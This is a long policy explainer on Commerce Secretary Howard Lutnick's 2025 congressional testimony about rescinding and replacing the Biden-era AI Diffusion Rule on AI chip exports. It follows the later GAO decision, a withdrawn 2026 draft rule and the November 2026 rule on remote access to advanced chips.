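# Howard Lutnick's 2025 testimony to Congress on replacing the AI Diffusion Rule

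## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and what did Commerce do to it in May 2025?

Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, testified before a Senate appropriations subcommittee on June 4, 2025 and before a House one the next day. In part of his testimony, he criticized the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation on worldwide exports of advanced AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last week in office, and described the terms on which allies would get chips instead. Three weeks before the hearings, his department had announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, but by the time he testified it had done less to the rule than headlines suggested.

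### Why the US licenses chip exports

American companies need a license to export certain goods that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets one. BIS can announce in advance that it will probably approve certain applications (a "presumption of approval") or probably deny them (a "presumption of denial"). It can also create a license exception, which lets a seller export without applying if the sale meets set conditions.

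BIS brought advanced AI chips under this system in October 2022. It wanted to keep foreign military and intelligence services, above all China's, from using them for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the controls to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the export rules), wherever those companies operated. Even a small shipment to China needed a license, while buyers in countries such as Poland and Brazil could generally order any quantity without one.

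### How the rule worked

The January 2025 rule closed that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasoning in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of advanced chips running together for months. This produces each model's weights, a file of numbers that a thief can copy and send anywhere. A government can therefore influence who has such models by controlling where large clusters of chips are located and where the weights are stored. To control both, BIS required a license for advanced chips and certain weights going to any destination in the world, with some exceptions.

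The rule's effect on buyers depended on their country. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany, kept nearly unrestricted access. Companies based there could receive chips without a license once they had certified that they would not pass them on. Nothing changed for arms-embargoed countries and Macau, which still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country fell into a middle group, which was the subject of most of the rule's provisions.

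BIS measured quantities there in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. From 2025 through 2027, each country in the middle group could receive licensed chips up to a total of 790,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the same figure for "advanced GPUs". BIS would presume approval below the cap and refuse further licenses once a country reached it.

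| Limit for the middle group | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year, no license needed | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved national data center company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

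The last two rows deserved more attention than they got. A country could host more computing power than its cap allowed, because chips delivered to data center companies through a separate BIS vetting route did not count against the cap. A company from the middle group could apply to become a "national validated end user". If approved, it got its own allowance for each country, which rose every quarter through 2026, and several such companies could operate in the same country. BIS set the allowances so that each company's cluster would stay about a year, or one generation of models, behind the size needed for the most advanced training.

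The conditions for validated end user status were heavy. A national validated end user had to come from a country whose government had an arrangement with Washington. Every validated company had to keep Chinese-made advanced chips out of its supply chain and account for its own chips twice a year. The security annex also set requirements for the building, banning windows in the server areas and requiring either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

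### The 50 percent provision

Companies from the United States and the eighteen partners could apply for the broader status of "universal validated end user", which let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries under one authorization. In return they accepted limits on where they put their chips, set out in paragraph 6 of the annex on validated end users in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations. No company with universal status could place more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the eighteen partners, or more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A company with headquarters in the United States also could not "transfer or install more than 50% of its total AI computing power" outside the United States.

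The 50 percent rule applied to American companies that had received universal status. The percentage was calculated on two reporting dates a year from the advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. An American cloud company with universal status that owned the equivalent of 200,000 H100s had to keep at least 100,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 50,000 in the middle group of countries, with no more than 14,000 in any one country. The 50 percent rule did not apply to a Japanese cloud company with universal status, or to an American company that had never sought that status. It also did not require half of the world's AI chips, or half of those Nvidia sold, to be kept in the United States.

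### The control on model weights

The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS would review license applications to export these weights outside the partner countries with a presumption of denial. But companies based in the United States or a partner country could store the weights at their own sites in middle-group countries if they met the security requirements.

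BIS exempted every model with published weights from its controls on model weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, since no one would have reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download for free. The controls covered only possession of the weights, so customers abroad could still use American models over the internet.

### The arguments for and against

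As evidence for the licensing requirement, BIS cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. If a buyer in one country can act for a company in another, controls on exports to China alone will miss some chips, and a worldwide license requirement at least lets the government see where the chips go. BIS also cited assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks. It argued that letting the largest clusters spread in stages would leave time to study each generation of models before the next one became widespread.

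The case for the caps was weaker. It depended on a forecast of how large training clusters would grow by 2027, and on the assumption that a country refused American chips would go without. Chipmakers attacked that assumption most strongly. Nvidia called the rule misguided on the day it came out and warned that it would weaken American competitiveness. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, complained that the administration had rushed the rule out without real consultation. Its formal comments, SIA (2025), were among 67 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded. The two sides also disagreed widely about paperwork. BIS expected only about 800 additional filings, which is few for a worldwide licensing system, but the number of filings is a poor measure of the sales that a cap prevents.

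Allied governments objected to how the rule grouped countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the partner list, so Poland, a NATO ally, was grouped with most of Africa and Latin America. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission said it was concerned about limits on selected member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split also meant that companies in Warsaw and Berlin would have bought the same chips on different terms, despite sharing a single market.

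Republican lawmakers mostly repeated the industry's arguments. The consulting firm ML Strategies summarized their concerns as being about stifled innovation and free trade. In April 2025, a group of Republican senators asked Lutnick in a letter to withdraw the rule, arguing that buyers facing limits would turn to Chinese suppliers. Whether buyers would have done so by 2027 depended on how many good chips China could make and spare for export. BIS did not work through that question for the middle group of countries in its published reasoning.

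### The announcement of May 13, 2025

The rule took effect on January 13, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. In the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Commerce criticized the rule for imposing "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The only immediate measure against the rule was an instruction from Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, to enforcement staff not to enforce it.

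BIS said in the release that it would repeal the rule formally through a later regulation and would also write a replacement, but gave no date for either. It did not say whether the replacement would have caps or country groups, or what a foreign government would have to do to get chips, and promised only a "bold, inclusive strategy" with trusted countries. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* told clients that the release offered neither a timeline nor the intended content. ML Strategies reported that month that a Commerce spokeswoman would not give a timeline either and indicated that the administration was still deciding on the best course.

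The rule remained legally in place after Commerce's announcement, although many readers thought it had been rescinded, and Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department "has rescinded" it. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force, and exporters were relying on Commerce's promise not to enforce it. The older controls on China also stayed in force, and Commerce added to them the same day with three pieces of guidance, on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on letting American chips train Chinese models, and on spotting diversion in supply chains.

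### The Government Accountability Office decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the rescission Commerce had announced was a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress and gives legal opinions. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress can then use a special procedure to strike it down.

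Commerce replied on January 30, 2026 that it had only initiated a rescission. It argued that the release marked the start of a rulemaking and was not a final decision, and that the instruction to staff only told the public how the department meant to use its discretion. But Commerce had published two versions of the release. The web page said the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF used "initiated."

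GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on May 12, 2026. It agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not a final action it could review, because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. It disagreed with Commerce about the non-enforcement policy, because that policy was complete on the day Commerce announced it, applied to every exporter, and was not a draft open for comment.

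The harder question was whether the policy counted as internal procedure, which the act exempts. Commerce cited earlier decisions in which GAO had let agencies change their enforcement practice without reporting to Congress, including one on a Justice Department order to prosecute all illegal border crossings. GAO answered that the order had only redirected prosecutors' effort and had not changed migrants' legal duties. Commerce had set aside an entire regulation, so its licensing and reporting duties no longer applied in practice. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it harder to describe the policy as internal.

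GAO therefore concluded that Commerce had to submit the non-enforcement policy to Congress before it could take effect. By then, exporters had relied for a year on a policy that Commerce had never submitted, though GAO did not spell out this implication.

The GAO opinion had little effect. GAO cannot make an agency file anything, and there is no public sign that Commerce submitted the policy. Congress could have passed a resolution of disapproval, but as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, that requires the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and President Trump was very unlikely to sign a resolution against his own administration's policy. There is no record of a vote on such a resolution. Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record as *U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter*, an entry that congress.wiki (2026) dates to May 18. The rule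 remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) covers that action.

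## What did Lutnick tell Congress, and what did lawmakers ask?

Lutnick defended his department's budget request in the Senate on June 4, and senators spent most of the morning on weather forecasters, tariffs, broadband grants and a program for small manufacturers. AI chips took up about seven minutes of the nearly two-hour hearing, according to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. Two Democrats raised the subject, Chris Coons of Delaware and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. No Republican asked about the AI Diffusion Rule.

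Lutnick's prepared remarks, the Department of Commerce's *Opening Statement* (2025), contained one general sentence about "new export controls" protecting advanced technology, followed by counts of arrests, convictions and seizures. They did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule, a replacement rule or chips for allies. He described his terms for chip exports only when Coons asked, and his answer took a little over a minute.

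### Half of all computing power on American soil

Coons told Lutnick that the administration had set the AI Diffusion Rule aside "without, to my knowledge, a clear replacement". He also feared that a deal with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would make the United States depend on computing power in the Middle East, and asked how Lutnick saw the deal. In May the two governments had agreed on plans for a very large AI campus in the UAE, and TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly to Allow AI Chip Exports to Allies* (2025) cited a press report that the country could get up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

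Lutnick replied that the administration agreed with Coons: "more than 50% of compute must be on our shores". That national goal was broader than anything in the AI Diffusion Rule. Coons had described the rule as requiring more than half of AI computing power to be in America, but its 50 percent provision covered only the chips of American companies that had obtained universal validated end user status.

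It would be hard to tell whether the country was meeting that goal, because Lutnick did not say whether he meant half of the world's AI computing power or half of what American companies own. He also did not say which chips counted or who would count them. The AI Diffusion Rule had at least required companies with universal status to calculate their own percentages, but Commerce had stopped enforcing it three weeks earlier.

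Lutnick offered one mechanism, saying that the UAE deal "required" a buyer of "a significant number of chips" to invest in the United States and build data centers there "for an equal amount of chips".

### Why matching does not guarantee a majority

Lutnick had promised that more than half of the total chips would be in the United States. One-for-one matching would not guarantee that, because it would produce only an even split within the UAE deal, and the total also depends on where everyone else puts their chips.

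Suppose the United States has 600,000 advanced chips and the rest of the world has 400,000. The UAE buys 200,000 for its own territory and pays for 200,000 more in American data centers. Other allies then buy 300,000 with no matching investment.

| | Chips in the US | Chips abroad | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600,000 | 400,000 | 60% |
| After the matched UAE purchase | 800,000 | 600,000 | 57% |
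| After the allies' unmatched purchases | 800,000 | 900,000 | 47% |

The UAE met its commitment in full, and the United States still lost its majority. Adding the same number of chips to both sides moves the American share toward 50 percent. Matched deals therefore shrink a leading country's percentage lead and never let a trailing country catch up. To keep a majority, the government would have to make other buyers match their purchases too, limit what they could buy, or rely on American companies to keep building faster at home than everyone else builds abroad. Lutnick may well have expected the last of these, but he did not say so. He also did not say that allies such as Poland or Japan would have to match anything.

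The example may also overstate the benefit of the matching requirement, because it assumes that none of the 200,000 chips in the United States would have been installed without it. If the UAE's money paid for a data center that an American company would have built anyway, the American total would not rise. Lutnick also gave no schedule, so a buyer could open its data center in the Gulf years before the American one.

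### An approved American operator

Lutnick described a different condition for allies, who could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator". An approved American operator would also have to run the cloud service connected to the data center. "So we control it while it's over there," he told Coons.

The two parts of the condition address different risks. A data center operator holds the chips, so it can notice if someone removes them and ships them elsewhere. A cloud provider rents out the computing power, so it knows which customers are using it, including a Chinese company that might rent access to chips in a third country. If both are American companies, the US government can investigate and punish them under its own law. The AI Diffusion Rule had tried to deal with the same problems partly by limiting how many chips a country could have, but Lutnick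 mentioned no such limit.

This would have loosened the rules for many buyers but tightened them for some. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in Germany or Japan could receive chips without a license and run them itself. A Polish university could order about 1,700 H100s a year without a license and install them in its own building. Taken literally, Lutnick's condition would have ruled out both arrangements, because neither buyer is an American operator. He may have intended exemptions for small orders or close allies, but he did not mention any. The condition would also have guaranteed business for American cloud companies and disadvantaged local competitors in the countries he was promising to treat better.

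An American operator is also a weaker guarantee of control than Lutnick suggested, because the data center stands on foreign soil and the host government can send in police or pass a law. Washington would also need people to check that operators kept to their terms, and it had very few abroad. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported the following week that the bureau wanted money to increase its overseas export control officers from 12 to 30.

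Lutnick did not say how a company would become approved, which countries counted as allies, or whether the UAE would have to accept American operators in addition to matching its purchases. Coons, short of time, thanked him and moved on to pharmaceuticals.

### Poland's place in the rule

Lutnick called the AI Diffusion Rule "illogical". As an example, he said Poland's prime minister had "hunted me down" to ask what Poland had done to be "a tier three".

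Poland was in tier two, not tier three. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, which the law firm Jenner & Block wrote for its clients, describes the rule's three groups of countries, commonly called tiers. Tier two was the middle group, and tier three was the embargoed countries, including China and Russia.

The difference was large in practice, because BIS would have presumed approval for Polish orders below the country cap and presumed denial for orders from tier three. Lutnick was quoting the prime minister, who may have made the error, but he repeated it to a Senate subcommittee as evidence against the rule, and nobody there corrected him. Two days later, TrendForce repeated the story and called tier three the strictest category without noting that Poland was not in it.

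The rule did give Polish companies worse terms than their German competitors, so Lutnick's underlying complaint was reasonable even though his story was inaccurate.

### How many chips China could make

Before he turned to the rule, Coons asked how American production of advanced chips compared with China's. Lutnick said the United States was making 200,000 wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, against demand of 10 million. He said new plants from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would raise production to 1.2 million wafers, or about 12 percent of demand.

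Lutnick first said of China that "they say they're making them and they are not", because the United States had restricted the tools needed to make the best chips. Coons cited a *Financial Times* report of fewer than 400,000 chips a year, and Lutnick thought the number was "probably closer to 200,000". This is a count of chips and cannot be compared directly with his figure of 200,000 American wafers, because one wafer yields dozens of large AI chips.

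Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee a similar but more carefully defined number on June 12. He said that Huawei would be able to make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year and would deliver most of them within China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Zafar reported the figure as a maximum in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Unlike Lutnick in his Senate testimony, Kessler also warned against "a false sense of security" and said that China was "catching up quickly".

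In his question, Coons had rejected the argument that if the United States does not supply the UAE, China will. Critics of the AI Diffusion Rule made the same argument about the middle group of countries. Lutnick's own estimate supported Coons, at least for 2025. If Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips that year and would keep most of them in China, it could not have come close to replacing the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year that the UAE reportedly stood to receive, even if each Huawei chip had been as good. The estimate is much weaker evidence about 2027 or 2028, when many of the planned data centers would still be buying chips, and Kessler's warning matters for those years. Coons had asked Lutnick directly how he viewed the argument, but Lutnick's answer did not address it.

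### Van Hollen's request for the UAE text

Van Hollen raised the UAE again about half an hour later, worried about its ties to China. He said the two countries had recently held joint military exercises called Falcon Shield and had hailed a "golden era" in their relations. He asked Lutnick to commit to sending Congress the text of the agreement, with its side letters and security annexes, before the government issued any export licenses.

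Van Hollen asked for the deal documents to go to Congress, but Lutnick did not commit to sending them. He offered to go over the deal with Van Hollen privately and said the State Department would have to decide whether to make it public. When Van Hollen pressed his request, which was to share the documents with Congress rather than publish them, Lutnick said that this would also need the State Department's approval.

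Van Hollen then cited a precedent from 2024, when the Republican-led House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined a much smaller deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company. The committee had called for Congress and the executive branch to vet that deal, and for an official intelligence assessment of the risks, before the government let it go ahead. Van Hollen asked whether that had been good advice. Lutnick said he did not know what the committee had been addressing. He added that the whole administration had discussed the UAE deal, and that it was "not a legally-binding commitment" but a framework.

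That answer weakened what he had told Coons. If the deal was not binding, it could not by itself require the UAE to build anything in the United States. The government could still have enforced the matching through licensing, because the older export controls required a license for chips going to the UAE. BIS could have approved each shipment only after work had started on the corresponding American data center, but Lutnick did not say that it would. Licensing was also the reason for the deadline in Van Hollen's request, since Congress would have much less influence over the terms once the chips had left.

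Van Hollen, who made the request, already had reason to doubt that he would get an answer. He had opened the hearing by complaining that the department ignored nearly all inquiries from the subcommittee's Democrats. Jerry Moran, the Republican chairman, ended the hearing by asking Lutnick again for a spending plan that the law required the department to provide.

### No date and no legal form

Coons pointed out that the AI Diffusion Rule had no clear replacement, and Lutnick did not say when it would have one. He introduced his condition for allies with "our view is" and did not mention a regulation.

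News outlets described Lutnick's remarks differently. Axios wrote that he had addressed plans for "new guidance". *US to provide AI chips to allies with oversight, Commerce's Lutnick says* (Dress, 2025) called his remarks the administration's "most detailed plan yet" for a new export control regime, which was probably true given how little Commerce had published. TrendForce, citing the trade publication *Export Compliance Daily*, reported that Lutnick had suggested a new version of the rule was coming "pretty soon". The hearing transcript doesn't contain that remark, so if Lutnick made it, he did so elsewhere.

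The legal form mattered because each option would bind different people. A regulation would apply to every exporter and give foreign buyers a rule to plan around. Guidance would only explain how BIS interprets existing rules. The government could also have written the operator condition into individual licenses or agreements with particular governments, so it might have applied to some allies but not others.

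Until Commerce chose one of these, the condition had no legal effect. On the day Lutnick said that allies could have chips if an approved American operator ran them, a Polish company could in practice buy as many as it liked and run them itself. The older controls generally didn't require a license for Polish buyers, and Commerce was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

Moran gave Lutnick a final minute to correct or expand on anything he had said, and Lutnick used it to thank the subcommittee. Senators could still submit written questions, which Moran asked Lutnick to answer within 30 days. The Senate Appropriations Committee's page for the hearing, *A Review of the President’s Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), has no written answers.

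### The House hearing

Lutnick appeared before the House subcommittee the next morning. The official record of the hearing is the House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for 2026* (2025). No contemporary account of the hearing mentions a question about the AI Diffusion Rule, its replacement or chips for allies.

Meng (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, devoted her opening statement to the National Weather Service, withheld funds and program cuts (*Ranking Member Meng Remarks at Fiscal Year 2026 Department of Commerce Budget*). The Census Project's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Testifies on Fiscal Year 2026 Funding Request* (2025) recorded several questions about the Census Bureau. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that Lutnick called for stricter enforcement of export restrictions and told members that the Chinese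 "are behind us" in the race for AI supremacy but were working with their central government to win.

Eight House Republicans wrote to Lutnick in July about a replacement for the rule. In *Alford Letter to Secretary Lutnick re AI* (Alford, 2025), they credited his Senate testimony with "key elements" of a framework and did not mention the House hearing. Two of the eight, Mark Alford and Ben Cline, are listed as members of the House subcommittee.

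## Did a replacement rule appear?

BIS never published a rule setting general terms for allies to buy AI chips. It drafted one and withdrew it after 15 days of review. Eight months later it issued a narrower rule, mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips abroad, and used the same document to repeal most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Two letters in July 2025

The eight House Republicans who had praised Lutnick's Senate testimony wanted him to turn it into a rule quickly. They argued that investments under way that year would shape the world's technology for decades. In the letter, which the Office of Representative Alford (2025) released on July 17, they asked him not to return to "Biden's tiers and caps". They wanted security controls and customer checks on technology designed to train the most advanced models, but asked that other American technology "flow freely".

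In the Senate, Lutnick had not distinguished between chips for training models and chips for running them. He applied his American operator condition to AI chips in general. The distinction would also have been hard to write into a regulation, because the same chips can do both. BIS would have had to judge buyers by the size of their clusters or by their stated use.

Two weeks later Elizabeth Warren and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They agreed that the old rule was too complicated (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), but they wanted its successor to retain the provisions that encouraged companies to keep in the United States most of their computing power for training frontier models. They also wanted the new rule to set strict security requirements for data centers abroad. They cited semiconductor manufacturing as a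 warning, because the American share of world production had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent.

Their request was closer to the old 50 percent provision, which applied to each company separately, than to Lutnick's goal for the whole country. BIS could have satisfied both letters by dropping the country caps and keeping a home-share requirement for American companies. All ten signers assumed a replacement was coming.

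### The plan for a "more streamlined framework"

Commerce had planned to issue a replacement. Federal agencies regularly list the rules they intend to write in the Unified Agenda. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the spring 2025 entry, in which BIS said it would issue "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad securely and intended to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule. The reference to "portions" was more modest than the May press release, and it turned out to be accurate.

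The next notable chip rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January. It eased sales of Nvidia's H200 chips but changed policy only for China, so it did not carry out this plan.

### The draft of February 2026

On February 26, 2026, OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft regulations, listed a rule from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation". Chemical Facility Security News (2026) identified it as the next stage of the rulemaking that produced the AI Diffusion Rule, under a new title.

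BIS did not publish the text, so the public knows the draft only through press reports. It would have barred exports of AI chips to any country without US approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld described stricter conditions for larger orders. Foreign companies ordering up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to Washington. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, the drafters were considering also requiring the foreign country to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

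The second condition resembled the one Lutnick had described to Coons for the UAE, but it applied to any country that wanted a large enough number of chips. A country could also have met the draft's condition with security guarantees, without building anything in the United States. Neither report mentions Lutnick's other condition, an approved American operator.

Freifeld wrote that the plan departed markedly from the Biden approach, and it did on quantities. The old rule would have capped a middle-group country at about 50,000 H100s through 2027 unless it qualified for more, while the draft set no fixed ceiling but attached more conditions to large orders. On licensing, the draft was close to the rule that Commerce had criticized, because both covered the whole world. It might have been stricter for the closest allies, since under the AI Diffusion Rule a German company needed only its own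 certification, not an assurance from the German government.

Commerce responded to the first press reports on March 5 with a post on X. It acknowledged internal discussions about formalizing the approach it had taken in its deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and said it would not go back to the AI Diffusion Rule. It withdrew the draft on March 13.

The government gave no reason. An unnamed official told Reuters that the text "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration over how to combine AI dominance with national security. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* instead blamed pushback from the American AI industry, without naming a source. Both explanations may be true, since industry objections would have strengthened the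 position of officials who already disliked the draft. The former official's explanation came from someone with government experience, but it was still a guess.

### Lutnick's return to the Senate

Lutnick testified to the same Senate subcommittee on February 10, about two weeks before the draft reached OIRA, and again in April, the month after its withdrawal. Rev's *Commerce Department Budget Hearing* shows that the senators who opened the questioning in April asked about other subjects instead of the withdrawal. Moran pressed Lutnick about $21 billion in unspent broadband money. Van Hollen asked about unanswered letters, including one on Lutnick's contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Shelley Moore Capito asked about weather ships and support for manufacturers.

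Jeff Merkley and Gary Peters questioned Lutnick in February about manufacturing grants, Epstein and the census, according to Rev's *Lutnick Congressional Testimony*, but neither asked about a replacement rule. Another member could have asked, but no known statement by Lutnick at either hearing updates what he told Coons in 2025.

### Chinese subsidiaries and the cost of delay

While Commerce was deciding what to do, its non-enforcement policy created doubt about an older control, the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS said it would not enforce the rule, an exporter could conclude that BIS had suspended everything in that section.

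The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS said exporters still needed licenses for these subsidiaries because the requirement was older than the rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that this closed an ambiguity left by the rollback. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* was harsher, reporting that Commerce itself had created the opening and that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped through it in a year.

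The guidance left it unclear what would happen to those chips. If the license requirement had never lapsed, anyone who sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary without a license had broken the rules. But BIS wrote that "bona fide operators" of data centers could keep using their chips "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on July 14, Republican Bill Huizenga asked Kessler, the head of BIS, why Chinese companies could keep advanced Nvidia chips that they had obtained by smuggling or through loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a license should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called the answer circular and unacceptable.

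It is hard to say how much of this a prompt replacement would have prevented. BIS could have ended the doubt at any time with a page of guidance, as it eventually did. But if it had formally repealed the old rule in 2025, it would have had to state which requirements survived, and exporters would have had a regulation to consult.

### "I don't want to replace the diffusion rule"

At the same hearing, Kessler told members, "I don't want to replace the diffusion rule", and said he did not think it deserved a replacement. He added that there would be "future regulatory action in the area of chips and AI", according to Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld.

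Kessler's bureau had promised a replacement fourteen months earlier. He may have meant only that he did not want another system of the same kind, which Commerce had already said in March. But if he meant his words literally, he was abandoning that commitment. He offered further regulation on chips instead, but did not promise that it would set out how allies could get them.

The old rule was meanwhile still on the books, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reminded clients in its midyear review.

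### The November 2026 rule

By late August, Commerce was working on a rule about remote access, in which a customer in one country uses chips in another over the internet. It released the text in mid-November, and the rule took effect on November 19. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, then the former chief executive of Nvidia. The scandal may have sped up the rule, but the August reports show that it did not prompt it.

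Commerce was not even the author, by its own account. In the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, under an executive order.)

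The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, so it took effect before BIS had considered public comments. It repealed the worldwide license requirement, which left the country caps with nothing to limit. It also removed several license exceptions and the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

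Two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survived. One is a license exception for advanced computing manufacturing, which helps companies move chips through the supply chain, for example to a factory that packages or tests them. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which lets US controls apply to chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips largely in Taiwan, so controls limited to goods shipped from the United States would miss many of them.

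### Renting chips to Chinese companies

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, including in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

The November rule closes much of that gap by controlling the chips sent to the data center. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. BIS will decide applications case by case.

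Suppose a Malaysian operator has two data centers and rents 400 H100s in each to Chinese customers. Each site falls below the threshold on its own, but if the operator has networked them to work as one, BIS counts all 800 H100s, which exceeds it. The license requirement then applies to new advanced chips for the data center, including those that Chinese customers won't use. An operator with a small Chinese business therefore has a strong reason to give up that business or move it to a separate site.

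The threshold is low, at less than half the computing power that a buyer in the middle group could order each year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to combine them to train a large model.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see online, are exempt. BIS considers them a smaller security threat. The exemption is hard for operators to apply, because a chip that runs recommendations can also train a model, and the operator has to know which its customer is doing.

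The rule also applies to data centers that already have their chips. A data center that later takes on enough Chinese business will need a license. Those that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of past deployments contestable. Operators can cite the two advisory opinions they had relied on for years.

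### Five more countries

Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting rules.

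The exemption is the part of the rule closest to Lutnick's idea of an approved American operator. In Malaysia, an American cloud company can receive chips without the license a Malaysian company needs, which gives it an advantage in speed and certainty. But the November rule has no approval process for operators, and a Malaysian company can still run its own chips if BIS grants a license. Outside the five countries and those that already needed licenses, most foreign buyers can run their own chips without U.S. permission, as long as they keep their Chinese business below the threshold.

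| | AI Diffusion Rule | Lutnick in June 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where exports need a license | Worldwide, with exceptions | Not stated | Countries covered before 2025, plus five |
| Limits on quantity | Caps for middle-group countries | None mentioned | No country caps |
| Computing power kept in the US | At least 50% for US companies with universal status | More than 50% nationally | No minimum |
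| Investment in US data centers | Not required | Equal number of chips, for the UAE | Not required |
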